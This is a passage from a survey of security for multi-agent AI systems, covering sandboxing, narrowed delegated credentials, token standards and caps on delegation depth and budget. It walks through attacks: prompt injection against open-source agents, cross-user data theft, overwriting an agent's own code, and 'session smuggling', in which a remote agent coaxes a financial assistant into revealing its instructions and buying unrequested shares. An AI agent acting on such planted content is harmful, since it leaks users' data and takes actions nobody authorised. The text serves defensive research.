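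Later projects have worked on narrower problems. Rashidi's survey includes ceLLMate, which controls a browser agent by checking the requests it sends to websites, because the agent can't change a site without sending a request. DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's environment within a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Another design groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and its developers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded. Rashidi also finds that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark, so nobody can yet say which one an operator with a limited budget should add first.

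### Tools that share one context

Even an agent with its own virtual machine normally uses one context for all its tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a script that runs several programs in turn. The operating system stops those programs from reading one another's memory, so they can exchange data only through explicit channels. In an agent, the result of each tool call stays in the context, so a hostile contract that the agent has read can influence the email it writes next.

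Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. None had a deliberate policy for isolating successive tools from one another. Some separation happened by accident when an agent summarized a long conversation to save space. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own small context with defined inputs and outputs, and argue that this is feasible.

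They also ran 16 attacks on the agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as credentials and the agent's own code. Nanobot blocked all five, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. Yet on all four agents, one user could extract data from another user's session. NemoClaw's sandbox isolated the agent from the computer, but the users' sessions all ran inside that same sandbox.

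When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, they could no longer steal another user's data within their budget. Most of the other attacks still worked, some after rewording.

A related weakness is that the software running the agent's loop often shares a container with the files the agent works on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* links this choice to several security and scaling problems. An agent that can change any file in that container may be able to change the software meant to control it. Pirch and colleagues overwrote the agent's own code on OpenClaw.

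### When the session carries the attack

An attacker can try more than once while a session stays open. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. It involves agents that communicate through A2A, a protocol for connecting agents from different organisations. One agent sends a request to a malicious remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent adds messages to the conversation, adapting each one to the replies. It then returns the expected answer, which is normally all the user sees.

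In Unit 42's demonstration, a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news. The research assistant responded with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another run, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work, and Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it. The attack could work over any protocol that keeps earlier messages, not just A2A. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

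A separate virtual machine wouldn't have helped the financial assistant, because the messages arrived through a conversation the assistant was supposed to have. Unit 42 recommends ending a session that drifts from the original request, and asking the user to approve important actions through a channel the model can't influence. Inheritance modes could provide another defence. The assistant could give the news request to a new subagent with no portfolio data, trading tool or memory of the conversation. The remote agent would then learn very little, however long it questioned the subagent.

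### What still has to cross the boundary

Even a well-isolated subagent has to return a result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents report to the main agent, while the members of an "agent team" share a task list and message one another directly. Planted text therefore has many more paths through a team.

The result enters the parent's context, where the parent's next subagent may inherit it. Suppose reader 14 includes a planted instruction in its summary, and the orchestrator then starts a checker with a full copy of its context. The checker receives the instruction even though it never had contact with reader 14. If the orchestrator starts all 20 readers before it opens any summaries, no reader can inherit an instruction this way, but a checker or mailer started later still can.

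How much an attacker can send this way depends on the format. In IsolateGPT, software can check simple types such as dates and whole numbers, but free text needs a person's approval or a standing permission. Wu and colleagues also list web addresses among the types that software may be able to check. This seems risky because a valid address can contain a long message.

The form that the contract readers fill in can carry much less information than a 200-word summary, which has room for more than a thousand characters. If the form accepts a price of up to $10 million in whole cents, a date within the next ten years, and one of four liability terms, it allows about 1 billion × 3,650 × 4 combinations. That is roughly 44 bits, or five to six characters of ordinary text. An attacker would have to spread a planted instruction over many sessions to get it through the form.

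## How does giving each subagent its own narrowed credential work?

In the restricted version of the contract system, each reader agent has a credential for only one contract and one summary. If a reader instead holds a token for the whole contract folder, running it in a separate session does little to contain it. To restrict each reader, the operator gives every agent an identity, issues a new token at each delegation, ties that token to its holder, makes it expire quickly, and checks it outside the model on every call. Standards exist for most of these parts, but no single standard covers them all.

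### What a stolen shared token gives away

A bearer token works for whoever presents it. In the careless contract system, all 22 agents share one. Suppose the hidden paragraph causes reader 14 to post that token to an outside web address. The attacker can then open contracts and send company mail from any computer for up to 30 days, even if the operator shuts reader 14 down. Cancelling the token would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the other 21 agents.

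An attacker can steal a token without fooling a model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives the example of an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and uses it for a new transaction, perhaps with a larger amount. The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't show who is using them. It also warns against tools forwarding an agent's token to other services, since each service that handles the token is another place to steal it from.

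Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small version of the careless arrangement, in which the main agent passed one broad token unchanged to its subagents and tools, and the model itself decided which actions to allow. They tried four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, pushing an agent beyond its task, and taking over a subagent. All four worked, as was nearly certain given that the system had no defence against any of them, but the result gives a baseline for comparison.

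### An identity for each agent

An enforcement point can't apply different rules to reader 14 and the mailer unless it can tell them apart. SPIFFE, an open standard that companies already use to identify programs, gives each program a name such as spiffe://company.example/contracts/reader-14. Before issuing a credential for that name, the identity system checks evidence about the program, such as where it is running and what started it. The credential is short-lived, and the system replaces it automatically. The credential normally comes with a private key, which the reader can use to sign a message and prove its name.

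Kasselman and colleagues, like Bhushan, want to keep credentials away from the model by having the software around it do the signing. But if the agent can run commands in the container that holds the key, it may still be able to read the key.

An agent's identity doesn't determine what it may do. MacGuire (2026) points out in *xChk* that SPIFFE can't convey which person is behind an agent or how the work reached it. The file server could verify that reader 14 was calling, but not whether anyone had asked it to read contract 14. SPIFFE also needs an administrator to set things up in advance, which is awkward when an orchestrator starts agents on demand.

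### A new token at each delegation

OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets an agent swap one token for another instead of passing on the original. The agent sends an authorization server a subject token, which represents the party whose authority is in use, and may add an actor token, which identifies the agent that will act. The server can return a token that has a narrower scope, expires sooner and works at only one service.

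The new token has an "act" field, which names the current actor and can list earlier ones inside it. Reader 14's token might show that the reader is acting for the head of purchasing and that the orchestrator acted before it. But RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower, and it allows services to use the earlier actors only as information. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the field records who acted but not which limits applied at each step. So the file server can't use this field to check whether reader 14 has more authority than the orchestrator had.

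The list of actors can also be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness called delegation chain splicing, which became public on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026. A compromised agent submits a subject token from one job and an actor token from another. The server could check that the two belong together and refuse if they don't, but RFC 8693 doesn't require this, so the server may sign a token for a delegation that never happened. If reader 14 obtained a token from a payroll job, it might get a new one showing that the payroll job had delegated work to it.

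Macaroons, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, put the narrowing into the token itself. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. In the contract system, it would work like this:

1. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives the orchestrator a token with the code *t₀* = HMAC(*K*, token identifier).
2. The orchestrator adds the restriction "contract 14 only" and computes *t₁* = HMAC(*t₀*, "contract 14 only").
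3. It gives reader 14 the identifier, the restriction and *t₁*, but keeps *t₀*.
4. The file server, which knows *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with *t₁*.

The reader can add another restriction by using *t₁* as the next key. It can't remove "contract 14 only", because it would need *t₀*, which nobody can compute from *t₁*. The orchestrator can therefore narrow a token without contacting a server.

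The weakness is that every service that checks a macaroon this way needs *K*, and anyone with *K* can also create new tokens without restrictions. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, rejects macaroons for this reason. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that can't be used to create one. Biscuit tokens also carry their rules in a small logic language, which a service can evaluate offline (Kuri, 2025, *Vouchsafe*). Asor objects that Biscuit doesn't use an IETF format and needs a logic engine. This is a compatibility problem rather than a security problem, and it would matter little to a company that controls all its own services.

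The parent keeps all of its own access under each of these methods. After the orchestrator creates a token for reader 14, it still has its own broader one.

### Tying the token to its holder

Anyone who has a copy of a macaroon or Biscuit token can normally use it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) prevents this for OAuth tokens. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short message about that request with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

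Mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity when they open a connection, gives similar protection. However, Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and gateways often end one connection and start another, which breaks the link to the original caller. DPoP's signature travels with the request, so it can pass through these intermediaries.

DPoP protects against token theft but not against a compromised agent. If a planted instruction makes reader 14 request another contract, the software around the model will sign that request just as it signs legitimate ones. DPoP also doesn't restrict what the token permits.

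A short lifetime limits how long a thief or a compromised agent can use a credential. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a separate token for every approved tool call. In its example policy for a bank, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

### A check on every call

Before comparing reader 14's request with its permissions, the enforcement point checks the token's signature and expiry date, confirms that reader 14 is the one presenting it, and makes sure nobody has revoked it.

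Many existing services can't check narrow tokens. A mail provider, for example, may accept only its own OAuth token, which covers the whole mailbox. Sweeney proposes putting a delegation server between the agent and the service. The server stores the broad token in a vault, checks the agent's narrow token, makes the call and returns only the result, so the agent never holds the broad token. The vault would be a valuable target, though, as the theft of customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment showed.

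| Mechanism | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A name that an agent can prove, with a short-lived credential | Who delegated the work and what the agent may do |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | A new token for each delegation, with a list of actors | Mandatory narrowing and a reliable list of earlier actors |
| Macaroons | Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove | A way to check tokens without sharing the issuer's secret key; binding to one holder by default |
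| Biscuit | The same kind of restrictions, which services check with a public key | An IETF format; binding to one holder by default |
| DPoP | Proof that the caller has the right private key | Any limit on what the token permits |

An operator could use all five and still leave a tool open to calls that bypass the enforcement point.

### The grant and the narrowing rule

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines the grant an agent should receive as *G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩. The holder *h* is the agent that may use the grant, and the purpose *p* is the job the grant is for. *L* is the set of labels on the data the agent may handle, *O* the operations it may perform, and *S* the sinks it may send data to. The depth *d* is how many further delegations may follow, and *r* records whether anyone has revoked the grant. The prototype leaves out an expiry time,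 although an operator could add one.

The contract system's grants might look like this:

| Field | Orchestrator | Reader 14 | Mailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Orchestrator | Reader 14 | Mailer |
| Purpose | contracts | contracts/read-14 | contracts/send-report |
| Labels | Contracts 1–20, report | Contract 14 | Report |
| Operations | Read, write, send, delegate | Read, write | Send |
| Sinks | The agents' sessions, 20 summary forms, the head of purchasing's inbox | Its own session, summary form 14 | The head of purchasing's inbox |
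| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Revoked? | No | No | No |

DelegateGuard allows an action only if the caller holds the grant, the stated purpose falls within *p*, the operation is in *O*, every label on the data is in *L*, and the destination is in *S*. The grant and all the grants above it must also still be active.

When a parent with grant *Gₚ* creates a child grant *G꜀*, the narrowing rule requires the child's purpose to be the same as the parent's or a part of it. The rule also requires *L꜀* ⊆ *Lₚ*, *O꜀* ⊆ *Oₚ*, *S꜀* ⊆ *Sₚ* and *d꜀* < *dₚ*, where ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. A parent with depth 0 can't delegate.

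Suppose reader 14 now obeys the hidden paragraph. It asks for contract 3, and DelegateGuard refuses because that label isn't in its grant. It tries to email the prices, but it has neither the "send" operation nor the outside address. It then tries to start a helper but can't, because its depth is 0. Even with a depth of 1, it couldn't give a helper the outside address, because it doesn't have that address itself, and neither does the orchestrator.

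Under this rule, the orchestrator's grant must include everything its subagents receive. The orchestrator can therefore both read every contract and send email to the head of purchasing, so compromising it would do more damage than compromising any other agent. The company could reduce this risk by having trusted software, rather than the orchestrator, create the mailer's grant.

In DelegateGuard, a label is supposed to follow data when an agent copies or summarizes it. A report based on 20 contracts would therefore carry all 20 labels, and the mailer in the table couldn't send it. Trusted software would first have to replace those labels with "report", a step that security researchers call declassification.

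The agent must not choose the labels. Otherwise, reader 14 could pass the label check by describing contract 3 as unlabelled, because a set with no labels fits inside any *L*. Tran-Truong and colleagues want connectors, the software that links agents to data sources, to assign the labels. But in their tests with an adaptive attacker, the monitor relied on labels the agent itself declared, so an operator shouldn't copy that part of the prototype.

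The purpose field probably adds the least protection, because a compromised agent can state an acceptable purpose. In the tests, attackers gained nothing by manipulating the field, but only because the limits on labels and sinks still applied.

Recording labels as well as destinations gives more protection than a list of approved tools. In five tests, an agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts, while a fixed list of destinations allowed them.

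Tran-Truong and colleagues also planted instructions for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. We can infer little about today's leading models from these high compliance rates. The blocking rate isn't surprising, because each attack required an action outside the grant, which any correct implementation of the rule would refuse. The paper also proves that such a rule can't stop an agent from leaking data through a permitted destination that outsiders can read.

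### What *Delegation Without Trust* found

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for an agent system. Authority should trace back to a person and narrow with each delegation. Credentials should work only for their holder and expire quickly. The system should replace keys automatically, revoke authority promptly, and keep logs that reveal tampering. Software outside the model should make access decisions.

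With their default settings, three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements. They don't claim to be authorization systems, so developers have to add the controls themselves. The default settings of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, partly met some requirements because MCP's rules build on OAuth, but they included no rule for narrowing authority between agents.

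The evidence is stronger for LangGraph than for the other systems. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and saw forbidden calls go through, but they only read the code for CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification for MCP. Their two assessments of MCP also disagree on whether it partly covers key replacement, revocation and logging, so the individual ratings need some caution. An audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, independently supports their main finding about LangGraph. It found that LangChain and LangGraph don't recheck a model's calls, including the specific values in them, by default.

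Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has a SPIFFE-style identity. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the recipient can use. The broker also checks every tool call and logs the chain of agents behind it.

The broker stopped the four attacks that had worked with the shared token. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a child of a revoked token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so binding a token to its holder is only as reliable as the system that verifies identities.

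The best-known result comes from 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 actions with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

This setting was synthetic, with no live model and no real tools. The result also follows largely from the design. The broker refuses everything outside the subagent's grant, so the average of 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks the researchers assigned. The contract system gives a similar result without an experiment. With the shared token, reader 14 can read, change or delete any of 20 contracts, which makes 60 possible actions, not counting emails. With its own grant, it can only read contract 14 and write summary 14. If the company had 2,000 contracts, the shared token would allow 6,000 actions, while the reader's own grant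 would still allow two.

Dantuluri and Sundi also make this point, and say that the independence from system size matters more than the reduction. They are right, provided that someone can write equally narrow grants for real work, which their scenarios don't test. An agent investigating a slow website may need hundreds of actions, and a real broker would also have to translate each tool call correctly into an operation and a resource.

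Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield based on the same principles. They disclose this and say the results come from the separate test broker, whose code they haven't released. Their commercial interest is a reason to want a replication, though the basic comparison is easy to verify by reasoning.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacks on agents doing banking, travel, chat and office tasks. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 0% with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, though the agents completed fewer tasks. The reduction is not due to narrow tokens alone, because AgentCap also checks where important values came from. For example, it can refuse a payment if the recipient's name appeared only in an untrusted document.

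Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation between agents in small controlled scenarios, since the benchmark didn't cover it. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen authority or reuse it in another session. The researchers haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

These checks take very little computing time. DelegateGuard makes a decision in one or two microseconds, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes about 2.6 microseconds, and AgentCap verifies a chain of three delegations in about 0.15 milliseconds. By comparison, a call to a language model usually takes at least a few hundred milliseconds.

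### Who decides the first grant?

The narrowing rule guarantees that no subagent receives more than the first grant contains, but not that the first grant was sensible. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent's task, usually a request in ordinary language, to be turned into a list of permissions during planning, but they leave the method outside the scope of their draft.

In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called an adapter creates the first grant, and the model can't influence what that grant allows. The prototype uses a template for each type of task. Tran-Truong and colleagues expect an adapter in real use to combine templates with company rules and the user's confirmation. By default, unlabelled data can't leave the company, and a new outside destination needs approval from the user or a company rule.

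They tested what happens when the adapter makes a mistake. The test used 45 attacks across five office tasks, including email, scheduling and contract summaries, along with 45 legitimate actions. The enforcement software stayed the same while the researchers varied the adapter's output. Five of the 11 settings show the pattern:

| First grant | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
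|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| One extra outside sink | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Extra data labels | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Extra delegation depth | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A necessary operation missing | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

The extra sink was a "convenience" webhook, a web address that accepts data from other programs. With it added, DelegateGuard allowed all 15 attacks that sent data outside and all 15 that tried to pass wider authority to another agent. It stopped only the 15 that used revoked grants.

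Such a mistake would be easy to make. In the contract system, someone might add a webhook to let agents post progress updates to a chat channel. Legitimate work would continue normally, so nobody would have a reason to look at the grant again.

The test doesn't show that extra labels or depth are harmless, because its attacks mostly needed a new outside destination, which those settings didn't provide. For example, if reader 14 had the labels for all 20 contracts, it could copy other suppliers' prices into its own summary without using a new destination.

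Some systems, such as the earlier Progent, have a model write the permissions for each task. AgentCap's developers, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, compared Progent with their own handwritten policies, using GPT-4o for both. The two systems stopped about the same share of attacks, but Progent completed 59.6% of the tasks under attack and AgentCap 74.9%, mainly because the generated policies often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. Writing AgentCap's policies took human effort for each type of work.

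People make mistakes in policies too. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule prohibited. This kind of check can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, but it can't determine whether the company meant to let its agents post to a webhook.

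Asking the user to approve an action helps only if the answer reaches the authorization server, which issues tokens. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window is not enough. The server should ask the user separately, for example through a phone notification, and then issue a token for the approved action.

### How far MCP and the IETF cover chains between agents

The Model Context Protocol requires a client to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token. Under the protocol's July 2026 version, a server must check that any token it receives was meant for it. In the contract system, this check would stop a reader from using its file-server token at the mail server. It wouldn't by itself stop the reader from requesting contract 3, because both contracts are on the same file server.

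The July revision also has clearer rules for finding the right authorization server and for checking which server sent a response, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. These changes make client-server connections safer, but they don't fill the gap that Dantuluri and Sundi found in delegation between agents.

Many operators haven't implemented even the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 servers the researchers tested for OAuth problems had at least one.

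The IETF has started work on delegation between agents but has not finished a standard for it. In June 2026 it approved a new charter for its OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which includes new mechanisms for agents acting on behalf of users, sometimes across several organisations. By September, a second group, WIMSE, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a starting point. That draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Another document, on carrying identity between organisations, has been approved for publication, but Sweeney notes that it doesn't limit what each agent in the chain may do.

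Individual engineers have submitted several dozen other drafts on agent identity or delegation. For example, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for recording and verifying which agents handled a task. Anyone can submit such a draft, and most expire after six months, so operators shouldn't treat them as settled.

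Asor's draft comes closest to a complete token for delegation chains. Each child token contains a cryptographic fingerprint of its parent, so an attacker can't attach it to a different parent with more authority. To check reader 14's token, the file server would:

1. verify every signature in the chain, starting with the issuer's public key;
2. confirm that each child contains its parent's fingerprint;
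3. check that no child has wider permissions, a later expiry date or a higher depth limit than its parent, and that the chain isn't too long;
4. ask reader 14 to prove that it has the right private key;
5. look for the tokens in a stored list of revoked ones;
6. compare the request with the permissions in the last token.

If the orchestrator's token is limited to contracts 1 to 20, the reader's token must include a limit at least as strict. If the reader's token has no limit, the file server treats it as granting unlimited access and refuses the request. The server can check this without contacting the issuer, although its list of revoked tokens may be out of date.

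Engineers disagree about how much of this is necessary. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, who also worked on the WIMSE draft, argues that the identity community already has proven tools and should combine them instead of inventing new ones. Sweeney lists seven gaps in the existing standards, including that they don't require narrowing, but also builds on existing mechanisms and adds a server that approves every delegation. Asor wants tokens that services can check without such a server.

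The right choice depends mostly on who runs the agents. A company that controls its whole contract system can send every delegation and tool call through one broker. Dantuluri and Sundi's program is short, which suggests that the basic version isn't complicated. Asor accepts that a server at every step would make much of the information in the new tokens redundant. But if a supplier's agent joins the chain, the two companies may have no server they both trust, and they will need a common token format, for which there is no finished standard yet.

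Asor's format limits the length of a chain but not how many subagents one agent can start. The software that issues the tokens has to limit that number.

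## Do caps on depth, fan-out and total budget contain the damage?

Narrow credentials limit what each agent may do, but not how many agents there are. If a compromised agent can start subagents, an attacker can use a whole group of agents. An operator can cap the depth of the delegation chain, the fan-out, and the total budget for all the agents in a session. The caps on depth and fan-out limit the size of the group. The total budget limits how much the group can do, provided that every agent's spending counts towards it, which several published designs don't clearly require.

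### How many agents one agent can command

Suppose every agent may start *b* subagents and delegation may go *d* steps deep. A full tree then has *N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ agents. Multiplying both sides by *b* gives *bN* = *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ⁺¹. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels almost everything and leaves (*b* − 1)*N* = *b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1. For any fan-out above 1, therefore:

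*N* = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (*b* − 1)

With a fan-out of 5, the tree has 6 agents at depth 1, 31 at depth 2 and 156 at depth 3.

An agent writes its subagents' instructions, so the operator should assume that an attacker who controls one agent also controls everything below it. An agent *k* steps below the orchestrator has *d* − *k* steps left, and the same formula gives the size of its subtree. For a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3:

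| Steps below the orchestrator | Agents at this level | Agents that one of them commands, including itself | Share of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 156 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 31 | 20% |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | 4% |
| 3 | 125 | 1 | 0.6% |

Four-fifths of the agents are at the bottom and command no other agents, so letting them read untrusted text is much safer than letting the agents above them read it.

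Lowering the depth usually shrinks the tree faster than lowering the fan-out. With a fan-out of 5, reducing the depth from 3 to 2 cuts the tree from 156 agents to 31, while keeping the depth at 3 and reducing the fan-out to 3 leaves 40. The contract system has 22 agents, but it could grow to 463 if the 20 readers and the mailer could each start 21 more. A depth cap of 1 prevents this without hindering the work, since a reader has no reason to delegate.

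The fan-out cap has to count every subagent an agent has started, including those that have finished. Otherwise, an agent with a cap of five could start thousands over a long session, five at a time.

Even a small group of agents can do a lot of damage if nothing limits its running time or spending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the model calls cost $47,000. There was no attacker, and no reasonable cap on depth or fan-out would have helped.

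### Permissions copy safely, but quotas don't

Under the narrowing rule, none of the 31 agents in a compromised subtree has a permission that the agent at the top lacks, so their combined permissions also stay within that agent's own. Likewise, if every child's token expires by 10:10, the whole group loses access by 10:10.

The rule that a child may not have more than its parent does not limit the total across children. If an agent may send ten emails and gives each of five subagents the same limit, every subagent satisfies the rule, but together they can send 50.

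Muruaga's delegation budget shows how easy it is to miss this. The budget has six ceilings, which the infrastructure sets when the session starts and the agents can't raise:

- delegation depth
- cumulative blast radius
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost

There is no ceiling on fan-out. Each ceiling can stay the same or fall as authority passes down the chain.

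The second ceiling is the one in Muruaga's measure of which resources an agent can reach. In symbols, agent *pᵢ* can reach a resource *r* in its scope if blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max(*pᵢ*) − *β*consumed(*pᵢ*), meaning that the harm weight fits within what remains of the agent's ceiling. Muruaga calls the set of all such resources the maximal blast radius, and proves that it never grows from parent to child:

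1. The child's scope contains only resources that are also in the parent's scope.
2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
3. The child inherits the amount the parent has consumed, and can only add to it.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the child has no more left to spend than the parent, so any resource whose weight fits the child's remainder also fits the parent's.
5. The child's set is therefore contained in the parent's, and the same argument applies at every further step.

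Step 3 has to hold for the whole session. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1, the child has 0.7, and neither has used anything when the child starts. If the parent then uses 0.6, it has 0.4 left, but the child still has 0.7 unless the software also counts the parent's spending against the child's ceiling.

The theorem allows the ceiling to stay the same at every step, but Muruaga multiplies it by 0.7 each time as a cautious default. A starting ceiling of 1 falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.343. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a shared team document has a weight of 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14, so an agent three steps down could change the calendar but not open the document. But a customer's personal record has a weight of 0.72, so no subagent could read one, even if its only task was to answer that customer. To allow this, the operator would have to raise the starting ceiling, which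 would also give the orchestrator more room to do harm.

### Does the counter cover siblings?

The proof compares a child with its parent. It doesn't add up what several children of the same parent can do.

Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1 and starts 20 readers with a ceiling of 0.7 each. If each reader has its own counter, together they can use 14, although the session was supposed to stop at 1. Every parent and child still satisfies the theorem. In the tree with a fan-out of 5, the combined ceilings come to 3.5 at the first level, 12.25 at the second and about 43 at the third. The default multiplier would have to be 0.2 instead of 0.7 to keep the combined ceiling from growing from one level to the next.

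If all the agents draw on one counter, the total stays at 1 however many there are. Muruaga describes the budget as part of the session's state, which suggests a shared counter, but defines consumption along a chain and never states that siblings share the budget. The 99 delegation tests all gave the expected result, but they used chains of two to eight steps, so they don't show whether siblings share a counter. Adding a shared counter shouldn't be difficult, because the design already has a session-wide record for detecting forbidden combinations of actions.

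Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap leaves a similar gap. When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, the child's call budget and expiry can't exceed the parent's, and the remaining depth must fall by at least one. The example policy for a bank allows one payment per token and a maximum depth of 3. A supervisor with that token could give each of five workers a budget of one payment, and all five would pass these checks. If the gateway counted every payment against the supervisor's original token, only the first would go through, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe such a count or any limit on the sum of the children's budgets. The token's 30-second lifetime still helps, because it applies to all five workers at once.

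An operator can test any product for this weakness without attacking a model. The operator gives a parent agent a budget of one harmless action, has it delegate that budget to two children, and tells both to act. If both succeed, the limit applies to each agent rather than to the whole session.

### Dividing a total instead of copying it

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) solves the sibling problem for agents that rewrite their own code and start new versions of themselves. In its opening example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. Each successor passes a separate check that it stays within the original grant, but together they can spend 200 units.

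Zhu and Wang call the split into several successors a fork. A ledger outside the agents allows a fork only if the successors' budgets add up to no more than the predecessor has left. If the predecessor has spent 25 of its 100 units, its successors can have budgets of 40 and 35, but not 40 and 40. The ledger withdraws the predecessor's authority in the same transaction that activates the successors, so the old and new budgets can never be used at the same time.

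The amount spent plus all the remaining budgets then never exceeds the original grant, however often the agents fork. Spending moves units from "remaining" to "spent" without changing their sum, and a fork replaces one remaining budget with several that add up to no more than it.

An ordinary orchestrator keeps working after it starts its readers, whereas the predecessor in Zhu and Wang's scheme loses its authority. The accounting still works if the orchestrator's own share counts as one of the parts. With 75 units left, the orchestrator could keep 15 and give 3 to each of 20 readers.

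Zhu and Wang tested their ledger on 32 cases they had written, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it got all 32 right. A simpler rule that checked each successor separately got 29 right, and one of its three mistakes was to miss the copied budget. That score doesn't measure how often the simpler rule would fail in practice, because only one case tested copying between siblings and an attacker who found that gap could use it every time.

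Dividing the budget among agents also contains damage better than a shared pool. Suppose the contract system allows 60 file reads. If all the readers share them, reader 14 can use all 60 and stop the other 19 from working. If each reader gets three, reader 14 can waste only its own three. But some readers will have reads left over while others run out. Ye and Tan return unused budget to a common pool for agents that need more. This would be efficient for honest agents, but a compromised one could keep asking for more, so the operator would still need to cap each agent's total.

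### Keeping the count accurate

A shared counter can fail even when every agent is supposed to use it. Suppose 100 units remain and two subagents check the counter at the same moment. Each sees 100 and spends 80, so together they spend 160. Programmers call this a race condition. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second subagent wait until the first has checked the counter and recorded its spending.

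*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested several subagents sharing a spending cap. Without proper locking, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three other versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never exceeded it in 30 runs each. One of the three used Khan's own library for the programming language Rust, which prevents a program from compiling if it gives the same budget to two subagents. The library enforces the cap no more strictly than a correct lock does, but the programmer doesn't have to remember to add the lock. The library works only within one program, and none of the 21 agent projects that Khan surveyed is written in Rust.

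Spending on model calls is harder to count than emails, because nobody knows what a call will cost until it ends. Ye and Tan's software adds up the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) after each call and stops an agent that has used too many. In one test run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If 20 readers are running at once, each could overshoot by one call.

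Ye and Tan report no violations of the total budget in 50 runs of a three-agent system. But this result covers only what the software allocated, which it could easily keep within the total. Agents can use more than they are allocated, as the agent that used 56,000 tokens did.

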